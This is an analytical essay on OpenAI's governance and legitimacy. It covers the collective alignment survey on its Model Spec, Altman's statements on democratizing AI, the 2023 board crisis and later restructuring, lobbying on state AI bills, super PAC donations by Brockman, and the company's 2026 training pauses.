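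The roughly 1,000 participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. OpenAI showed each of them between 5 and 20 prompts for which the ideal response was a matter of opinion, rather than asking them to read the whole Spec. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their rankings. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time.

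If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, a model that ranked the four answers at random would agree with a participant on about half the pairs, so the baseline for the 80 per cent figure is 50 per cent, not zero. OpenAI also acknowledged that the model's earlier training on human preferences had probably affected how it read the Spec. A model trained that way would agree with people fairly often whatever the Spec contained. On the other hand, OpenAI had picked contentious prompts, and agreement about everyday requests would presumably be higher. The result is decent evidence that the Spec is not wildly out of line with what these participants wanted, but much weaker evidence that they consented to it, since they were judging answers and not rules.

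The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn them into proposed changes. A researcher read the participants' preferences and drafted changes, while a reasoning model separately drafted its own and kept those that brought the ranking model into closer agreement with the participants. The researcher noticed subtler things, such as that people would want an assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but reading by hand would not work for a much larger survey. OpenAI sent the final proposals to internal review without checking them with the participants.

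OpenAI adopted a clarification about political content, which was in its *Model Spec* (2025) by October. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) gives the wording before and after. The Spec already allowed general political persuasion, and the new text allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience" regardless of the topic, politician or party. The change is modest and mainly makes it harder for a model to refuse to write a speech because of who the candidate is.

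OpenAI did not adopt what participants wanted on two more controversial points. Many favoured allowing more political content tailored to particular people, and a large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI rejected the tailored political content because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. It postponed allowing erotica until it had done more research and product work. In the October Spec, a 41-year-old father who asks the assistant to change his mind about a candidate can get general arguments but no persuasion tailored to him. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* also prohibit individualised campaign messages, even if a person reviews each one before it is sent.

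OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored persuasion was reasonable. One such message does little harm and a million might swing an election, but a participant ranking four answers sees only a single case. OpenAI made much the same point when it noted that people had judged each answer without weighing wider social effects. But only OpenAI's own reviewers weighed the risk. Deliberation is meant to bring out this kind of consideration, and OpenAI could have explained the risk to the participants and asked them again. If they had changed their minds, the refusal would have had public support. Otherwise, OpenAI would have learned that it was overruling a considered opinion.

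By OpenAI's 2023 definition, the 2025 survey was fairly transparent, because the company published the data and acknowledged that it had turned down some proposals. But the participants neither exchanged opinions nor decided anything, though their answers did affect the rules. People in the 2023 projects had deliberated but had no power to change ChatGPT's rules. OpenAI also wrote that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy. The public therefore had the least influence over the bounds, which are the rules users cannot change.

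In March 2026 OpenAI was still "investing in" collective alignment, but it announced neither a second survey nor a public vote. Anyone at the company could propose a change to the Spec, and staff from across its departments approved the final version. OpenAI wrote that many changes had come from public feedback. It also hoped to make the transition to AGI "democratically legible", meaning that people can see the rules and object to them. Publishing the rules is valuable because outsiders can show when a model breaks them, but it does not let the public choose them.

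### A share in decisions, or access

"Democratizing" AI can mean giving people a say in decisions about it or letting them use it. Altman used the word in the first sense in June 2023, when, according to *Open Call to OpenAI to join a Global Constituent Assembly* (2023), he said that people should not trust OpenAI if, years later, it had not "figured out how to start democratizing control".

In "Our principles", from April 2026, Altman wrote that in addition to giving everyone access to AI, OpenAI had to ensure that key decisions were made through democratic processes and "not just made by AI labs". The word "just" leaves the labs a share of the decisions, but Altman did not say how large that share should be or which decisions are key.

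By August Altman was putting more weight on what people can do with AI. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) reports an interview in which he worried that a few companies or people would control AI and nobody else would have a say. He wanted people "to deeply control the future" and feared that those most frightened by AI would trade away "a lot of liberty for safety". He also predicted a boom in small businesses because AI gives their founders new abilities. His words quoted in TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* stop short of opposing all government regulation, although the article interprets them that way, and the next month he asked the UN Security Council for shared standards.

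The best argument for relying on access is that a single vote does little for the person who casts it. One vote among a hundred million on how ChatGPT should discuss religion will almost certainly change nothing, whereas a user who can customise ChatGPT gets the kind of answer she wants every day, even if most people don't share her tastes. Access may also spread economic power, if small firms can afford abilities that only large ones used to have. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* makes this case in its hopeful description of a future in which many people, companies and countries can "build, benefit, and hold power".

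However, a user can customise a model only within its bounds, and using ChatGPT more will not help her change bounds she finds foolish or too weak. Bounds also protect people who are not users. In one of the Spec's examples, the assistant must refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. The neighbour has an interest in that rule even if he has never used ChatGPT, and having an account would not protect him from the letter. The provider can also take away access, as OpenAI showed when it stopped taking new Pro subscribers.

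The Decoder reports that an OpenAI policy paper treats access to AI as fundamental to taking part in the economy, like literacy or electricity. This comparison shows why the two meanings belong together. Most people are content to use electricity without voting on how the grid works, but public regulators supervise the companies that supply it. Literacy helps people hold their rulers to account, but it does not replace elections.

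Access can largely replace a vote on defaults, but not entirely, because many people never change a setting, and OpenAI itself calls defaults "powerful". Access cannot replace a vote on bounds, but that does not mean the public has to vote on every line of the Spec. OpenAI presented its experiments as complements to government regulation, and an elected legislature, which debates in public and then makes a binding decision, comes closer to OpenAI's definition than either of its programmes did. Legislatures are slow and mostly national, so they are badly suited to deciding how a chatbot should talk about vaccines this month, but better suited to deciding whether anyone may sell automated persuasion aimed at individual voters.

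Altman told Politico in October 2026 that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's agency. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, reports that Altman also saw a remaining gap with Anthropic over regulation. Some trade of harm for benefit is unavoidable, since a model that could never help anyone do harm would be nearly useless. But Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected Altman to make that trade. Austin cites polls in which 63 per cent of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place, and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development.

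These polls have the same weakness as OpenAI's survey: respondents answer alone and do not have to work out what they would lose from a pause. They might accept more or less risk after deliberation. Still, the polls show that Altman cannot assume the public already agrees with him about how much harm to accept.

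## Control of OpenAI itself, and the charge of legitimacy-seeking

If the public has not agreed to the risks Altman would accept, it matters whether he and his company have the right to decide. "Legitimacy" can mean having the right to make decisions that bind other people. It can also mean, in a sense that goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, that people believe a body has that right. Drivers may obey an impostor in a police uniform, for example, and ignore a real officer in plain clothes.

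OpenAI has a legal right to train models, as any company does. Its leaders have said that this is not enough when the results affect everyone. Their critics reply that saying so makes people trust OpenAI to decide, and does nothing to give it the right. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. OpenAI says that key decisions about AI belong to the public.
2. OpenAI still makes those decisions.
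3. Nothing OpenAI has set up can bind it.
4. Its statements bring it trust and friendlier rules.
5. So, whatever its leaders intend, the statements win OpenAI legitimacy in Weber's sense without costing it a single decision.

Different critics make different parts of this charge. The philosopher Émile Torres, in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, quotes Altman saying that AI "has to be democratized" and objects that OpenAI never asked the public whether it wanted chatbots. Torres adds that the elected governance board Altman spoke of in 2016 never appeared, and that the actual board includes Altman, a retired general and several current or former executives. The claim about trust dates from the week of Altman's first Senate hearing, when Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* described his request for regulation as "a smart maneuver".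 O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, thinks the warnings give authority to the people who make them, because they present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only ones who can make it safe.

Torres accuses Altman of lying, which the argument does not require. The version above does not depend on motive, so evidence of good intentions cannot refute it. But its conclusion is also milder, because a company that sincerely wanted regulation and had no power to create it would also call for it, keep making decisions in the meantime, and probably gain trust. The way to tell whether OpenAI was sincere is to look at what it did when it had a chance to give up a decision.

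### Who can overrule Altman

In written testimony to the Senate in 2023, Altman described a nonprofit that fully controlled the business. He said its directors had a duty to the mission and most were independent, with no shares in the company. He added that binding agreements capped investors' profits and that AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". At a Bloomberg conference that June, he called for control of AI to be democratized, as Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman* reported. He also said there that the board could fire him, and that this was important.

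OpenAI had set up a board that could bind its chief executive, although the public had no vote on who sat on it. On 17 November 2023 the board removed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it and explaining little else. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

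The directors had the authority to decide, but the people whose cooperation they needed did not accept that authority. A board that had prepared better and given its reasons might have held out. But the employees also had money at stake, since OpenAI was arranging a sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Any board that tries to stop a profitable model will face the same kind of pressure.

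In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control and run the business as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Former employees and legal scholars asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, to prevent this. They based their case, in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, on OpenAI's own statements. Altman had said in 2017 that OpenAI wanted to be accountable only to "humanity as a whole", and Brockman had said its true mission was "for AGI to go well for humanity", whoever built it. The letter argued that OpenAI's founding documents made building AGI subordinate to that purpose.

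OpenAI gave up the plan in May 2025 after talks with both attorneys general. Under the restructuring it completed that October, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the company and appoints and removes its directors. The restructuring also removed the caps on investors' profits. The attorneys general agreed not to object on several conditions. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A foundation committee can halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it, and the committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board.

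These conditions bind OpenAI, so critics are wrong to say that nothing can. They also bring the company closer to public control than anything it had offered before, since voters elect both attorneys general. But the attorneys general can only hold OpenAI to what it agreed, and they have no say in how fast it trains the next model. When the restructuring took effect, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the board they were supposed to supervise. The critics would still be right to say that nothing OpenAI has set up lets *the public* bind it.

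### When lawmakers proposed rules

The European Union's draft AI Act put heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, and some lawmakers wanted to count general-purpose models among them. Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied against this and had told officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. OpenAI was asking for lighter treatment of its own product, but the request was compatible with Altman's Senate testimony, because he wanted licences only above a threshold that GPT-3 did not reach.

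California's SB 1047 was a much harder test of OpenAI's support for regulation. The 2024 bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down and eventually hire outside auditors. This was close to what Altman had recommended in 2023, except that the bill didn't require a licence. OpenAI opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government and that a state law could drive engineers and companies out of California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

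Of OpenAI's actions, its March 2025 request to the White House supports the critics most strongly. OpenAI asked for federal preemption, which means overriding state laws, as part of a *voluntary* partnership between government and developers. It had earlier opposed a binding state law on the ground that federal rules would be better. Preferring one national law to fifty state laws is reasonable, but the arrangement OpenAI requested would displace state laws without imposing binding duties of its own.

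In 2026, OpenAI dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, in the weeks after employees objected, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. It then endorsed SB 315, the Illinois law that will require annual independent audits, and suggested that this law and those of New York and California could set the standard for federal legislation. Supporting SB 315 was easier by then because two large states already regulated frontier developers, but OpenAI could still have opposed it, as did a group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that also opposed the New York law.

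### Whose money?

Brockman has become one of the largest donors in AI politics. He and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, according to filings described in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Andreessen Horowitz gave it $50 million. When Leading the Future launched, Fortune (2025) reported that it hoped to repeat the success of the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had helped unseat a senator critical of the industry.

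In 2025 the super PAC Leading the Future and its advocacy arm, Build American AI, ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption. Leading the Future then spent millions against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's frontier AI law. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the super PAC's network and a rival one, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, together spent $21.3 million for and against Bores in a single primary.

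OpenAI denies that any of this was its doing. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that the company has given nothing to any super PAC, that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Transformer disputes this separation. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer that OpenAI was one of four funders and that the "corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future denies ever receiving money from OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledges that its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, gave advice when the super PAC was starting, but says he is no longer involved. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, called OpenAI's account "outright lies".

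The filings are better evidence than Leamer's text messages, and they show that the donation came from the Brockmans, not OpenAI. It would be unfair to treat it as company policy, but it is relevant to how we interpret Brockman's own statements, since he co-signed the calls for an inspectorate in 2023 and for limits on superintelligence in November 2026. He explained the donation publicly by saying that the country "must work closely with builders, researchers, and entrepreneurs" to develop AI responsibly and stay competitive (quoted in Business Insider, 2026). He has also said he disagreed with some of the group's spending.

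The Brockmans did not make a second $25 million donation that Leading the Future had announced. Greg Brockman told staff in June that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to give more, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to a rival super PAC that favours tighter safety rules. Employees had overruled OpenAI's formal check on Altman in 2023, but by 2026 some of them had become an informal check on the company. Altman had no plans to put money into the midterms, according to Latent Space's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from PAC, says no plans for midterm donations* (2026).

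The spending does not appear to have achieved much. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reported that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the November election. The lobbying and donations show that OpenAI and its president sometimes worked against proposals that would have put their public position into law, but they are weak evidence that OpenAI's *statements* bring friendlier rules.

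### Do the statements win trust?

Altman's calls for regulation probably did win OpenAI some legitimacy in 2023. Quartz observed that senators treated him as a responsible steward, whereas they had been hostile to social media executives. He had reportedly charmed about 60 lawmakers at a private dinner the night before. The senators also had their own reasons to be friendly, because they regretted acting too late on social media and Altman was inviting them to act early on AI.

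When OpenAI formed its Collective Alignment team, a public relations representative emailed the news to a VentureBeat reporter, who giggled and wondered whether it was more than a PR stunt. The team had two members and had not yet changed any rules. One member admitted that many would call the team's goal a "moonshot". After interviewing both members, the reporter concluded that the effort deserved applause, "PR stunt or not".

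By 2026 such statements drew much more suspicion. Ars Technica noted that OpenAI released its recommendations for superintelligence the same day The New Yorker published an investigation into whether Altman could be trusted to keep the company's promises. Krietzberg (2026), in *The Great A.I. PAC Crackup*, read Altman's June visit to Washington as an implicit plea not to overregulate OpenAI. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, compared the November proposal to a headline from the satirical newspaper The Onion: "If only there was someone who could do something about it."

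The premise about trust therefore fits 2023 better than 2026. The claim about friendlier rules is harder to establish for either year. The United States has no agency that licenses AI, but the Trump administration's dislike of regulation explains this at least as well as anything Altman said.

### Participation washing

Scholars had described a narrower form of the charge before OpenAI ran its grants. In 1969 the planner Sherry Arnstein classed consultation as "tokenism" when the people consulted have no assurance that their views will count. Mona Sloane and colleagues warned in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) that AI developers could use participation this way. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in *Democratising AI* (2023) that developers should not pass off wider access to AI as a share in governing it. OpenAI knew this literature. It had warned its grant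 applicants against participation washing, and it thanked Seger and two of her co-authors in the announcement.

OpenAI has a good answer to the accusation of deceit. From the start, it called the grants non-binding and a complement to regulation, and it admitted that a truly democratic process is "a high bar to meet". Nobody who read this could think OpenAI was giving them a vote. But the answer doesn't dispute that OpenAI still decides, and it concedes that the grants could not bind the company.

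### Governments, rivals and the cost of pausing

Only a government can create a licensing agency or inspectorate with power over every developer, so it is unfair to blame OpenAI for failing to build one. This defence answers only part of the charge that nothing binds the company, because companies can bind themselves. OpenAI once did so with its profit caps, and it could sign a contract giving an outside auditor the power to delay a release. The defence also does not explain why OpenAI opposed the binding duties that a legislature tried to create with SB 1047.

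Competition better explains why OpenAI keeps making the decisions itself. If it stops alone, a less careful rival may take the lead, and the public will be no safer. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued in November 2026 that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground. With common rules, each developer would know what its rivals had to do. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman had told staff in September that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs.

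This is a strong reason not to stop alone for long, but a weak reason to avoid specific commitments. OpenAI could publish a limit that takes effect only once Anthropic and Google have accepted the same one. Until then OpenAI would give up nothing, and afterwards the limit would bind all three. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed, but they offered no terms that a rival could sign. Rivals also don't always speed up when one developer slows down. On the day OpenAI proposed its limits, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, though a delay of weeks is much easier to accept than one of a year.

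OpenAI's own pauses are the best evidence that its leaders mean at least some of what they say. It suspended some training for two weeks in August 2026. On 20 September it halted training, evaluation and tool use on its top models, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), and that pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The claim that the pauses hurt OpenAI competitively is believable. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that OpenAI's operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion in the second quarter, on revenue of $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's revenue had passed $11.5 billion. The new monitoring also used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

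A company interested only in appearances would have preferred to give up less, so the pauses count against Torres's view that OpenAI's leaders do not care what happens to the public. They do not weaken the premises that OpenAI makes the decisions and that the public cannot bind it, because OpenAI chose when to stop and when to start again. Liu also quotes commenters who pointed out that outsiders cannot distinguish a pause for safety from one used to cover for a training run that went badly. The outside auditor that OpenAI is due to hire under the White House accord could tell the difference if OpenAI gives it access to the training records.
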